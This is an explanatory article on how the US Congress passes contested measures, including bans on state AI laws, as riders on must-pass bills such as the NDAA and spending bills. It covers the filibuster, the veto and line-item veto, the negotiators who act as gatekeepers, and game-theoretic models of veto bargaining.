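# Passing AI Law Through Must-Pass Bills in the US Congress: Riders, Vetoes and Removal

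## What are must-pass bills and riders?

A must-pass bill is one whose failure would hurt most legislators and the president so much that nearly everyone expects it to become law. Members who cannot pass a contested measure on its own often try to attach it to such a bill, and since 2025 they have tried this several times with AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate struck a temporary ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. In December 2025 negotiators kept a similar ban out of the annual defence bill.

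A rider is a provision attached to a bill on another subject, or a provision in a spending bill that makes policy. The bill that carries it is called the vehicle. The Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for most abortions, is probably the best-known American rider. Congress first put it into a spending bill in 1976 and has renewed it every year since, but has never passed it as a separate law.

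Both AI bans were attempts at preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can override state rules on any subject within its powers. It has sometimes done so without replacing them with much, as when it deregulated air fares in 1978. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described Republicans circulating language of this kind in November 2025. A ban with an end date is a moratorium, and lawmakers are still proposing one. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

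Those four companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so the category is awkward to define in a statute. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses training compute as a proxy and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. A broad enough federal preemption clause would override it.

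### Sixty votes in the Senate

To become law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical words and then go to the president. The House needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate requires a cloture vote of three-fifths of the Senate, or 60 of its 100 members. Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, traces the filibuster to an 1806 change in the Senate's rules that removed the procedure for closing debate by simple majority. Senators once had to hold the floor and keep talking to filibuster a bill, but now they only have to object.

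Much of the appeal of riders is that they can pass the Senate without 60 senators supporting them, as long as 60 want the must-pass bill enough to accept the rider. Republicans hold 53 seats until January 2027, so a free-standing AI bill needs at least seven votes from the other side to reach 60. The next Senate will have 56 members in the Democratic caucus, who would need four Republican votes (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*).

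### Four vehicles

Congress attaches most riders to four kinds of bill. These bills differ in what stops if they don't pass and in how long a rider lasts.

| Vehicle | What lapses if it fails | How soon | Senate votes needed | How long its provisions last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) | Some defence authorities; no agency closes | Many on 30 September, others at the end of the year | 60 to end debate | Until repeal, unless the clause has an end date |
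| Appropriations bill or continuing resolution | Agencies' legal power to spend | At midnight on the day the money runs out | 60 to end debate | Usually one fiscal year, or the life of the stopgap |
| Reconciliation bill | Nothing, unless the bill renews something that is about to expire | No fixed date | A simple majority | Until repeal, unless the clause has an end date |
| Debt-limit bill | The Treasury's power to borrow more | Weeks or months after borrowing reaches the limit | 60 to end debate, or a simple majority inside a reconciliation bill | The new limit until borrowing reaches it or a set date passes; other clauses until repeal |

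The NDAA sets defence policy each year and authorises defence spending, but does not provide the money. The *Defense Primer* (2025), from Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service, counts fiscal 2025 as the 64th year in a row with an enacted defence authorisation. That record is the main reason for calling the bill must-pass, since the legal pressure to pass it is mild. Many of its authorities expire with the fiscal year on 30 September, and the committees try to finish by then, but recent acts have become law in December and the armed forces carried on in the meantime. The fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages, and a policy clause anywhere in it is ordinary law that no one has to renew, which makes the bill attractive to anyone trying to pass an AI clause.

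Congress funds federal agencies through twelve annual appropriations bills. It has enacted all twelve by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October only four times since fiscal 1977. When the bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels during negotiations, as Trapnell (2026) explains in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. If the stopgap expires before the bills are enacted, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided. Agencies must then send staff home unless their work falls under an exception, such as protecting life and property.

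Until 1980, agencies trimmed their activities during a funding gap but otherwise kept working, "believing that Congress did not intend that agencies close down", in the words of a government audit quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Past Government Shutdowns* (2026). Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti then advised, in opinions issued in 1980 and 1981, that the Antideficiency Act required them to stop. That advice, more than any vote in Congress, made spending bills such strong vehicles for riders. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) lists 23 gaps since fiscal 1977. Three fell in fiscal 2026, lasting 42 days across the whole government, 3 days across part of it, and 75 days at the Department of Homeland Security.

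A rider on a spending bill has this leverage, but it normally binds only for the year that the bill funds, so its supporters have to win again every year. The exception is a continuing resolution, which generally extends the previous year's riders along with its funding.

A reconciliation bill changes taxes and spending programmes to fit a budget plan that Congress has already adopted. Debate on it is limited, so a simple majority of the Senate can pass it, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike matter that is extraneous to the budget. No law obliges Congress to pass a reconciliation bill. The 2025 bill was hard to refuse because it extended income tax cuts that would have expired at the end of that year and raised the debt limit by $5 trillion. The defence package that the Trump administration wanted Republicans to pass by reconciliation in late 2026 had no such deadline, so Congress could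 more easily have dropped it, along with any rider attached to it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, would say only that it was an open question whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*.

The debt limit is a legal ceiling on what the Treasury may borrow. If Congress neither raises nor suspends it, the Treasury can shift money between accounts for a while, but after that it could not pay all the government's bills on time, including interest on its bonds. This would be the most serious of the four failures, and Congress has always acted before it happened. Debt-limit bills are irregular vehicles for riders, because years can pass between them and leaders often fold the increase into another bill, as they did in 2025. The 2023 law that suspended the limit included many other provisions, such as approval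 for a gas pipeline through West Virginia and Virginia.

"Must-pass" is therefore a matter of degree. A lapse in appropriations shuts government offices, but a late NDAA does not. The current stopgap, which the Senate passed by 90 votes to 6 in August, expires on 11 December 2026 (CBS News, *Senate approves bill to fund government into December*). On 3 December, Thune filed a motion to advance a shell bill that could hold a new stopgap, the NDAA and a farm bill together. He told reporters that the NDAA could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on" (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The NDAA, which usually carries riders, would then be a rider itself. The spending deadline isn't absolute either, since Congress missed it three times in a single fiscal year. Appropriations bills may be more accurately described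 as bills that must pass eventually, with the harm from delay growing each day until they do.

### The president takes the whole bill or none of it

The Constitution does not let the president sign a must-pass bill and cross out its rider. If it did, riders would matter much less. Under the Presentment Clause, reprinted in the Clinton Presidential Library's *Veto Power*, every bill that passes both chambers goes to the president: "If he approve he shall sign it, but if not he shall return it". Returning the bill is a veto, which Congress can override with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. George Washington understood the clause to mean that he had to "approve all parts of a bill, or reject it in toto".

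Congress tried to change this by ordinary statute with the Line Item Veto Act, which Bill Clinton signed on 9 April 1996. The Act allowed the president to sign a bill and then cancel individual items in it within five days. Congress could restore an item by passing a disapproval bill, but the president could veto that too. The Act covered only discretionary spending (which depends on annual appropriations), new direct spending (which does not, and includes most benefit programmes) and tax breaks for small groups of beneficiaries. Even if the Act had survived, the president could not have used it to cancel a clause that only made policy, such as a ban on state AI laws.

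The Line Item Veto Act did not last long. Six members of Congress who had voted against it sued the day after it took effect, but the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because they had shown no concrete injury of their own. In August 1997, Clinton cancelled a provision that excused New York from repaying disputed federal Medicaid money, as much as $2.6 billion by the state's estimate. On the same day he cancelled a tax break meant to help farmers' cooperatives buy food-processing plants. New York City, several hospital groups and unions, and a cooperative of about 30 Idaho potato growers could show that these cancellations had injured them, and they sued.

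They won *Clinton v. City of New York* by six votes to three on 25 June 1998. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces. He observed that a veto returns a whole bill before it becomes law, whereas a cancellation removes part of it afterwards. Removing part of a statute is repeal, which has to go through both chambers and the president just as enactment does. Stevens used the example of the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, the 500-page law that contained the New York provision. If one paragraph had been missing when the House voted, the Senate voted or the president signed, the law would not have been valid. Cancellation produced such a text, which neither chamber had voted on. Giving the president a different role in deciding the text of a law would require a constitutional amendment.

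The dissenters thought the majority had mistaken a spending power for a veto. Antonin Scalia wrote that there was not "a dime's worth of difference" between letting a president cancel an item and the old practice of letting the president decide whether to spend an appropriation, a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Line Item Veto Act Unconstitutional* (1998). Stephen Breyer's argument bears more directly on riders. He pointed out that the early Congresses could have written each appropriation as a separate bill, which the president could then have vetoed individually. A modern Congress that puts its spending into a single massive bill cannot practically do that, and he saw the Act as a lawful way to achieve the same end. Breyer was in the minority, but he was right that the bigger a bill is, the harder it is for a president to use the veto against any one provision.

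The Justice Department concluded that the ruling undid every cancellation under the Act, including those nobody had challenged. Agencies got their money back, except for one item concerning mineral rights in Montana. Congress has never sent the states a constitutional amendment to create an item veto.

### Item vetoes and single-subject rules in the states

Unlike the president, the governors of more than forty states have an item veto, the power to strike single items from a bill and sign the rest. It usually applies only to appropriations, though a few governors have broader powers. In 2023, Governor Tony Evers of Wisconsin struck digits and a hyphen from a budget bill so that a school funding increase due to end in 2024–25 would run until 2425. The state's supreme court upheld the change in 2025.

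A simpler protection, the single-subject rule, probably does more against policy riders than the item veto. Some forty state constitutions limit each bill to one subject, and courts can strike down laws that break the limit. California has both protections. A statute there must "embrace but one subject", and the governor can reduce or delete items of appropriation. If Congress worked under a single-subject rule like California's, a ban on state AI laws inside a bill about soldiers' pay and shipbuilding could be challenged in court, even if it had passed by a large margin. The US Constitution has no such rule. Federal limits on unrelated clauses come mostly from the House's and the Senate's own rules, and each chamber can waive its own.

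## How does an unrelated provision get into a must-pass bill?

The people who assemble must-pass bills probably keep out more riders than the chambers' rules do. A member who wants an unrelated provision in the NDAA needs several people in turn to agree to it, or at least not to object. Most of them can refuse without holding a vote or giving a reason.

### From the committee draft to the floor

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version of the NDAA. In the House, the chairs of the full committee and its seven subcommittees prepare drafts called marks, and members propose amendments at meetings called markups. The easiest way to get a provision into the bill is to persuade a chair to include it in a mark, because opponents then need a majority to remove it. If the chair declines, the sponsor needs a majority to add it.

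To offer a provision on another committee's subject, a member typically first needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to have the bill referred there, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same requirement applies to provisions in the marks. The letters spare the NDAA delays in other committees, but a chair with no role in defence policy can keep an amendment from coming up by withholding a letter. A clause overriding state AI laws would probably need a letter from House Energy and Commerce, and one on chip exports would need a letter from House Foreign Affairs.

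The Senate committee usually holds its markup in closed session and reports a text that nobody has formally introduced. Outsiders may therefore not see a provision until after the committee has approved it.

When the House bill reaches the floor, the Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer. The Speaker in effect chooses nine of its thirteen members, so an amendment the Speaker opposes rarely gets a vote, however many members would support it. The committee has sometimes allowed hundreds of amendments to the NDAA, and the House adopts many of them in large bundles.

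The Senate has no such committee. Senators normally decide by unanimous consent which amendments get votes, so any senator can block the arrangement. Less contested proposals go into a manager's amendment, a package that the members in charge of the bill assemble and the Senate adopts as a whole. Staff first check each item with senators' offices, and the managers usually drop anything that draws a firm objection, since a dispute over one item could block the whole package. In October 2025 senators agreed to vote on 17 separate amendments and a manager's package of about 50 largely uncontroversial measures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Shutdown could delay Congress 'getting serious' about AI policy*. Sponsors of AI clauses tried to use the same kind of package for the fiscal 2027 bill.

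Sometimes one senator's objection blocks votes on other senators' amendments too. In December 2021 Marco Rubio, then a senator from Florida, blocked a deal for votes on about twenty amendments because it left out his amendment on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang. The Senate never passed its own version of the NDAA that year.

House leaders assemble manager's amendments too. McKissick (2024) found in *Legislating Under Restrictive Rules in the United States House* that leaders can use these amendments to win members' votes for rules that restrict other amendments, though they do so inconsistently.

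### The closed talks

The chair and the senior minority member of each Armed Services Committee negotiate the final text in private. For the fiscal 2026 bill, they were Mike Rogers and Adam Smith in the House and Roger Wicker and Jack Reed in the Senate. Congressional staff call a group like this the Four Corners. Any of the four can hold out against a provision, so the minority party has more power in these negotiations than in a House markup, where the majority can outvote it.

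A refusal at this stage is often negotiable. For *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) interviewed ten people, mostly congressional staff, about how Congress attaches non-spending bills to large spending packages. A House committee aide said that each of the four corners starts by naming something big it must have, even if the other three dislike it, and called these demands the "tent poles" of the deal. The negotiators then trade smaller items, many of them bipartisan. A leader who wants a provision badly enough can therefore get it by accepting someone else's.

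The negotiators can go beyond what the chambers have passed. *Tricameral Legislating* (Grossman, 2006) described how House–Senate negotiating committees had increasingly added provisions that neither chamber had passed and removed provisions that both had. Early gatekeepers therefore have less power than they appear to. If a House chair refuses a waiver letter for a clause in May, negotiators may still discuss that clause in December. If one of the four leaders blocks it in December, there is usually no time left to revive it.

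The negotiators also ask the committees that handle a provision's subject to clear it. No rule requires this, but Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees said that leaders almost never accepted an add-on without it. One of them, Tom Cole, who now chairs House Appropriations, said that both the party leadership and the chair of the relevant committee had to agree. Staff have their own reason to check carefully, because approving a provision that later turns out to be flawed embarrasses their chair. Clearing a ban on state AI laws would mean going to the Commerce Committee in the Senate and back to Energy and Commerce in the House, this time with the senior Democrats also having a say.

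The Speaker and the Senate majority leader are the last gatekeepers. They decide when the finished text comes to a vote, and either can insist on a change first. They are also the most likely to press for a late addition, because members turn to them after failing everywhere else.

### Why there is often no conference report

Traditionally, the House and Senate settle their differences over the NDAA in a conference committee. The committee writes a conference report, which each chamber must accept or reject without amendment. Congress used this process for only one of the five NDAAs from fiscal 2022 to 2026, the one for fiscal 2024. For the other four, leaders took an unrelated bill that at least one chamber had already passed, replaced its contents with the text negotiators had agreed on, and sent that text between the chambers as an amendment to the bill.

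The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025 began as a wildlife conservation bill. On 11 December 2024 the House voted 281 to 140 to put the NDAA into that bill, and a week later the Senate accepted the House's version unchanged by 85 votes to 14.

A formal conference requires each chamber to have passed its own version first, and in three of those four years the Senate had not. Sending a bill to conference also takes an extra step in the Senate that opponents can filibuster. The rules that confine a conference report to matters in dispute between the chambers do not apply to an exchange of amendments, so negotiators can add new material more freely.

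For most members, the result is much the same whether or not a conference writes the final text. They get one vote on a very long bill, because the House normally considers it under a rule that allows no changes and the Senate majority leader can fill every slot for amendments. When there is no conference, the negotiators publish an explanatory statement in place of the conference's.

### Riders on spending bills

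Spending bills have similar gatekeepers, with the leaders of the Appropriations Committees and their subcommittees in place of the Armed Services leaders. When the twelve bills run late, Congress often combines several of them into one, called an omnibus. The committees still make most of the decisions. A former Republican leadership aide in the Senate told Reynolds and Hanson that the committees' clerks did 90 per cent of the work and that party leaders had to resolve about 2 per cent. Difficult policy riders were among the issues that reached the leaders.

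The usual form is a limitation rider, which begins with words such as "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to" and then names what Congress wants an agency to stop doing. House rules generally forbid changes to existing law in a spending bill but allow a clause that only withholds money.

Limitation riders can be quite precise. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* identified clauses in the spending act for 2008 that stopped agencies from finishing particular rules, regulating a whole area, or enforcing existing rules. Other clauses made agencies wait until a condition was met. Congress had renewed some of these provisions in each of the nine earlier years that the report covered.

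Committees also give agencies directions in the explanatory statement that accompanies a spending bill. They may ask for a study or say how much of a large sum should go to one programme. These directions have less legal force than a rider because Congress does not enact the statement, so they are easier to obtain. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service close a treatment programme for disabled children that committee reports had repeatedly endorsed, because no statute required the agency to spend money on it. Agencies mostly follow such directions anyway, since the same committees will write their next budget.

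A continuing resolution has less room for new policy. Clauses that depart from the previous year's terms are called anomalies, and the White House budget office usually sends Congress a list of the anomalies it wants. Many extend expiring laws. The continuing resolution of November 2025, for example, revived a lapsed law on sharing information about cyber threats. Committees seldom hold a markup on a continuing resolution, so party leaders and the heads of the Appropriations Committees decide nearly everything in it. They have good reason to keep it short, because each new clause could lose votes just before funding runs out.

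### The medical marijuana rider

One limitation rider has shielded state medical marijuana programmes from federal prosecutors for more than a decade. The House voted down versions of it six times, starting in 2003, before adopting it in May 2014, and Congress enacted it that December in the spending law for fiscal 2015. The rider is a single sentence that lists the states with medical marijuana laws and bars the Justice Department from using money from the act to prevent them from implementing those laws.

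The Justice Department at first read the rider narrowly, arguing that prosecuting a grower or a dispensary did not stop a state from implementing its medical marijuana law. In 2016 a federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. McIntosh*, which combined ten sets of cases from California and Washington. The court held that the department could not spend money prosecuting people who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law. Defendants could ask a judge to stop the prosecution.

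But the rider did not change the federal ban on marijuana. The judges warned that Congress could restore the money at any time, and that prosecutors could then charge people for things they had done while the rider was in force. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most federal crimes, so a grower who relied on the rider in one year could still be charged if a later Congress dropped it within that time.

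The rider's supporters therefore have to get it renewed in each spending law. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions asked congressional leaders to drop the rider, and the House Rules Committee refused to allow a floor vote on it. But the Senate Appropriations Committee had already put it in its own bill, and the negotiators kept it despite the House committee's refusal.

The same wording could stop a federal agency from writing or enforcing an AI rule, but it could not by itself stop California from enforcing a state AI law, because California does not need the Justice Department's money to do so. Congress could deny federal grants to states with such laws, but a state willing to lose the grants could keep its law. A direct ban on state AI laws has to be ordinary legislation.

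### How much law is made this way

Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only about 300 become law under their own names. Many more become law inside other bills. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) call these bills hitchhikers and try to count them.

Researchers used software that compares texts, much as a plagiarism checker does, to find whole bills that had reappeared inside laws enacted by the same Congress. Over two decades, about half of all the bills that became law did so inside other bills, according to the researchers' summary in LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House.

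This is probably an undercount, because the researchers left out bills that Congress enacted only in part and bills carried over from an earlier Congress. But their count covers every kind of law that can carry another bill, not just must-pass ones. In an earlier project, they traced the Affordable Care Act, the 900-page health insurance law of 2010, to a seven-page House bill on mortgage help for military personnel. They found hundreds of links between the final act and other bills, including some by Republicans, although no Republican voted for the act.

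The political scientist Glen Krutz, whose work Reynolds and Hanson draw on, defined omnibus bills as unusually long major bills that covered at least three broad policy areas or ten narrower ones. Krutz found 242 between 1949 and 1994, and Congress enacted more than 98 per cent of them. Krutz also read accounts of 3,190 bills from 1979 to 1994 that had received serious consideration, judging by a standard reference work on Congress. Leaders had attached 511 of these bills, or 16 per cent, to an omnibus. Of those 511, 98 per cent became law, compared with 28 per cent of the rest.

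The gap between 98 and 28 per cent is not a reliable measure of the effect of attachment, because leaders choose what to attach and may choose bills that would have done well anyway. But Krutz found evidence that this selection is not the whole explanation. Bills that faced opposition in Congress were up to 30 percentage points more likely to end up in an omnibus, with other factors held constant, and the effect was larger still for bills that the president opposed. Bills on subjects split among many committees were also more likely to be included.

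Very prominent bills were much less likely to be included in omnibus bills. Krutz measured prominence by how much space the reference work gave a bill, and a bill one standard deviation above the average was up to 44 points less likely to be included. The proposed explanation is that members and presidents want to consider the biggest changes separately, and leaders who prevent this may face consequences later. Krutz concluded that omnibus bills probably work best for medium-sized changes. A ban on all state AI laws may be too big by that standard, while a reporting requirement for AI developers might not be.

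Limitation riders are harder to count because many start as a sentence in a committee draft and never exist as separate bills. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) used the volume of riders in spending bills to test a theory that riders move policy closer to what most legislators want. MacDonald's later study, *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, examined riders that blocked regulations between 1989 and 2009 and found support for the idea that they help Congress most when the president belongs to the other party. Congress can decline to fund a regulation even when it would struggle to enact a new law over that president's objection.

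### Do riders escape scrutiny?

The main complaint about riders is that they let Congress make policy without examining it. Devins (1987), in *Regulation of Government Agencies Through Limitation Riders*, argued that the way Congress handles spending bills prevents it from considering policy fully, but accepted that riders are sometimes necessary. The Center for Effective Government's *Policy Riders* objected that riders shut the public out of important policy debates. Nelson (2017), in *Unfaithful Execution of the Law*, argued that substantive limits on agencies in spending bills are unconstitutional. Courts have not taken that view, and in *McIntosh* they enforced such a limit.

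In one embarrassing case in November 2004, the House passed an omnibus spending bill before most members learned that one clause would have let staff of the Appropriations Committees see individual tax returns. Senate Democratic staff spotted the clause while the Senate was considering the bill, and Congress removed it before the president signed. A Roll Call opinion piece, *When Congress Acts in the Dark of Night Everyone Loses* (2004), argued that someone should have noticed the clause but that the way Congress had put the bill together made such mistakes "almost inevitable".

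The best evidence comes from Reynolds and Hanson's study, which identified 235 non-spending provisions that Congress had added to the omnibus spending laws of 2007 to 2016. They searched for matching text in bills that members had introduced earlier, and found at least one such bill for 94 per cent of the provisions, and an average of 2.4. Very few of these provisions, then, were made up at the last minute.

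Many unrelated provisions came from members trying to solve a local problem. One add-on in 2017 rescued a failing health plan for retired coal miners, some of whom had received letters saying their coverage was about to end. A committee aide described another bill that would have helped Louisiana homeowners who had discovered that they lacked clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. A handful of senators had been filibustering bills about public land, so committee staff looked for a must-pass bill to attach them to.

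Riders also give junior and minority members a better chance of getting their proposals into law than the ordinary process does. The majority party's share of the add-ons was lower than its share of all new laws in four of the five Congresses Reynolds and Hanson studied. *Crediting Invisible Work* (Eatough and Preece, 2024) gives the example of Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat. None of the 41 bills she sponsored in 2007 and 2008 became law, but two laws from those years included text she had written.

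However, earlier introduction as a bill is weak evidence of scrutiny, since members introduce thousands of bills that nobody examines. Reynolds and Hanson also checked whether the add-ons had received a hearing, a markup and a committee report. The add-ons had usually not advanced far through these steps, and had almost always received less formal consideration than the important laws of the same Congress. The argument that add-ons are adequately scrutinized therefore depends on the private clearance by committees. The evidence for that clearance comes largely from interviews with people who take part in it, and they may overrate how well it works. The vetting they described, such as checking an agency's maps for a land transfer, also suits a small local bill better than a new system of technology regulation.

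The study leaves out many of the provisions that critics worry about most. Reynolds and Hanson did not set out to examine legislative riders, and they did not systematically review the general provisions of spending bills, where most limitation riders sit. Their 94 per cent figure is therefore not evidence that anyone examined a rider that cuts off money for a regulation before Congress voted on it.

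Critics also complain that packages force members to accept provisions they would reject in a separate vote. Defenders concede much of this. The "tent poles" that the committee aide described are often provisions that the other side opposes but accepts to get its own. A former Senate appropriations aide told Reynolds and Hanson that late additions nearly always gain votes for a package. Even if that is true, most members may still dislike a particular clause.

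Senate leaders added an unrelated clause to the bill that ended the long government shutdown in November 2025. It let senators sue the government for at least $500,000 if investigators obtained their phone records without telling them. House members who objected could not remove the clause without sending the bill back to the Senate and prolonging the shutdown, so the House passed the bill with the clause in it. A week later, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause.

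## How does attaching a rider change the president's choice to sign or veto?

Some House members objected to the phone-records clause but voted for the bill anyway because they disliked a longer shutdown more. A president who receives a must-pass bill with an unwelcome rider must likewise choose between the bill as it stands and whatever would follow a veto. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied such choices with simple models in which one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse it.

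### The offer and the fallback

The original model, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), was about school budgets. A local official who wants the largest budget possible proposes a level of spending to voters in a referendum. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law has already fixed.

Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is 80, the voter will approve anything up to 120. If the fallback is zero, which would close the schools, the voter will approve anything up to 200. The voter wants the same schools in both cases, but the official gets far more money when refusal would close them. In 1987, Oregon changed its fallback from a level that was often zero or very low to at least the previous year's spending.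 Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

When members of Congress were proposing to review federal programmes from zero every five years to cut waste, Romer and Rosenthal also warned that the plan could backfire for a programme most members wanted to keep. An agency could ask for more money when the alternative was no programme at all. Must-pass bills work in much the same way. If a law has an end date, whoever writes the renewal has a chance to attach a rider.

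Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988), in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, applied the idea to the veto, with Congress making the offer and the president responding. If an annual spending bill isn't enacted, the fallback is normally a continuing resolution, which in the period they studied usually kept an agency's funding at the previous year's level or lower.

Suppose an agency received 100 last year and most members of Congress now want to give it 120. A president who wants 140 will sign, because a veto would bring only a stopgap at last year's 100, and Congress knows this. A president who wants 105 would prefer the stopgap to 120, but Congress can avoid a veto by offering 110, which is no further from 105 than 100 is. The threat of a veto can therefore lower spending but not raise it. Kiewiet and McCubbins also found this pattern in figures for 43 agencies.

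Overrides limit even the president's ability to lower spending. If the member whose vote completes a two-thirds majority would ideally spend 108, that member prefers anything below 116 to the stopgap. Congress can then pass a bill for almost 116 over a veto.

Kiewiet and McCubbins assumed that Congress would pass a stopgap funding bill. They argued that a threat to let an agency's funding fall to zero was not credible because members would hurt themselves by carrying it out. But their data ended with fiscal 1979, just before the Civiletti opinions led agencies to shut down during funding gaps, and their assumption looks less safe after three funding lapses in fiscal 2026.

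### Threats and staged vetoes

If Congress knew exactly which versions of a bill the president would sign, it would pass the one it liked best among them, and vetoes should never happen. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, warn against treating rare vetoes as a sign of a weak president, because the prospect of a veto may already have changed the bill.

One explanation for vetoes is that Congress misjudges the president. In an example from Cameron and McCarty, current policy sits at 0 on a scale and Congress wants 1. A moderate president wants 0.6 and would accept 1 rather than stay at 0. An extreme president wants 0.25 and would accept nothing beyond 0.5. If Congress doesn't know which president it faces, it can pass 0.5, which either would sign, or 1, which only the moderate would sign. Passing 1 is the better choice for Congress if the chance of facing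 the extreme president is below one half, but if the president does turn out to be extreme, he vetoes the bill.

A president can try to correct Congress's guess by threatening a veto beforehand. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) showed that a threat can carry some information even though threats are easy to make. Presidents who are happy with Congress's preferred bill do not want a compromise, so they have no reason to threaten. If the president makes no threat, Congress can therefore go ahead with that bill, but after a threat a compromise is safer.

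Some veto threats are bluffs. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) describes a president who threatens to veto Congress's version of a bill to get a compromise, but would sign that version if it passed. The bluff works because other presidents who make the same threat would carry it out. In Matthews's model, only compromise bills are vetoed, because a few of the presidents who make threats would reject any bill that Congress might want to pass.

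Another theory, which Cameron and colleagues attribute to Ingberman and Yao, is that a veto threat works because going back on it would hurt the president. "No new taxes" is a promise of this kind. Cameron and colleagues compared both theories with the record of 443 bills, and Matthews's theory fit better. Under either theory, a threat that names a rider helps Congress by identifying the clause it must remove to avoid a veto.

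A president may also veto a bill that would be better than nothing, in the hope of getting a better one. The moderate president, for example, wants 0.6 and has received a bill at 1. If Congress would respond to a veto with a milder bill at 0.5, vetoing could bring policy much closer to 0.6, but it risks getting no second bill. Cameron and McCarty calculate that this president should veto the first bill if the chance of a second is above 40 per cent, and otherwise sign it.

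Cameron built on this in a fuller model, published in 2000. Minor bills tend to disappear after a veto, but important bills have powerful supporters who bring them back. Cameron therefore predicts that presidents who disagree with Congress will veto important bills more often than minor ones, so importance does not by itself protect a bill. He also expects Congress to pass important bills again more often after a veto, with smaller concessions.

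Congress sometimes wants the president to veto a bill. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) treats the bill and the president's response as messages to voters, who know less about the president's views than Congress does. A hostile Congress can pass a popular bill that it knows the president will veto, to show voters how far the president's views are from theirs. Cameron and McCarty's version of the model predicts such vetoes mainly in election years, and on issues that matter more to the president than to Congress. Otherwise Congress would rather enact a law than provoke a veto. Provoking a veto of a must-pass bill is risky because members who need the bill lose it too, at least for a while. It makes more sense if they expect to pass a version without the rider soon afterwards.

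### When the president signs

None of these models was built for a rider on a must-pass bill, but a very simple one with invented numbers covers the main points. Let V be the value to the president of the bill without the rider, compared with no bill. The rider reduces that value by r, so signing is worth V − r. Let d be the harm to the president from the delay and blame that follow a veto. After a veto, there is a chance p that Congress sends a clean bill, meaning the same bill without the rider. If it does not, the bill dies. A veto is therefore worth pV − d.

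Leaving overrides aside, the president signs when

r ≤ (1 − p)V + d

The right-hand side is the largest rider the president will accept. It equals the value the president would expect to lose through a veto, plus the harm the fight itself would do to the president.

With V = 100, d = 10 and p = 0.9, the limit is 20. Suppose the rider reduces the bill's value to the president by 30. Signing is then worth 70 and a veto is worth 80, so the president vetoes the bill. If p falls to 0.5, a veto is worth 40 and the limit rises to 60, so the president signs the same bill.

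| Situation | V | p | d | Largest rider the president accepts | Response to a rider costing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bill very likely | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | Veto |
| Same, but the bill is worth half as much again | 150 | 0.9 | 10 | 25 | Veto |
| Clean bill as likely as not | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 60 | Sign |
| Congress will never send a clean bill | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 | Sign |
| Congress will certainly send one | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Veto |

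Raising the bill's value by half moves the limit only from 20 to 25. In the last row the bill is worth ten times as much as in the first, yet the limit is lower, because the president is in no danger of losing the bill. Congress's readiness to withhold a clean bill protects a rider more than the bill's value does. But when a clean bill is in doubt, a more valuable bill gives the president more to lose from a veto. With V at 100, the president will veto a bill carrying the rider costing 30 only if the chance of a clean bill is above 80 per cent, and with V at 1,000, only if it is above 98 per cent.

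Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, analyse the case in which the legislature does not follow a veto with a clean bill. In their model, the legislature can combine a project that both parties want with projects that only the party controlling the legislature wants, and a veto kills the whole package for that period. The president signs any package that leaves the president's party no worse off than having no bill.

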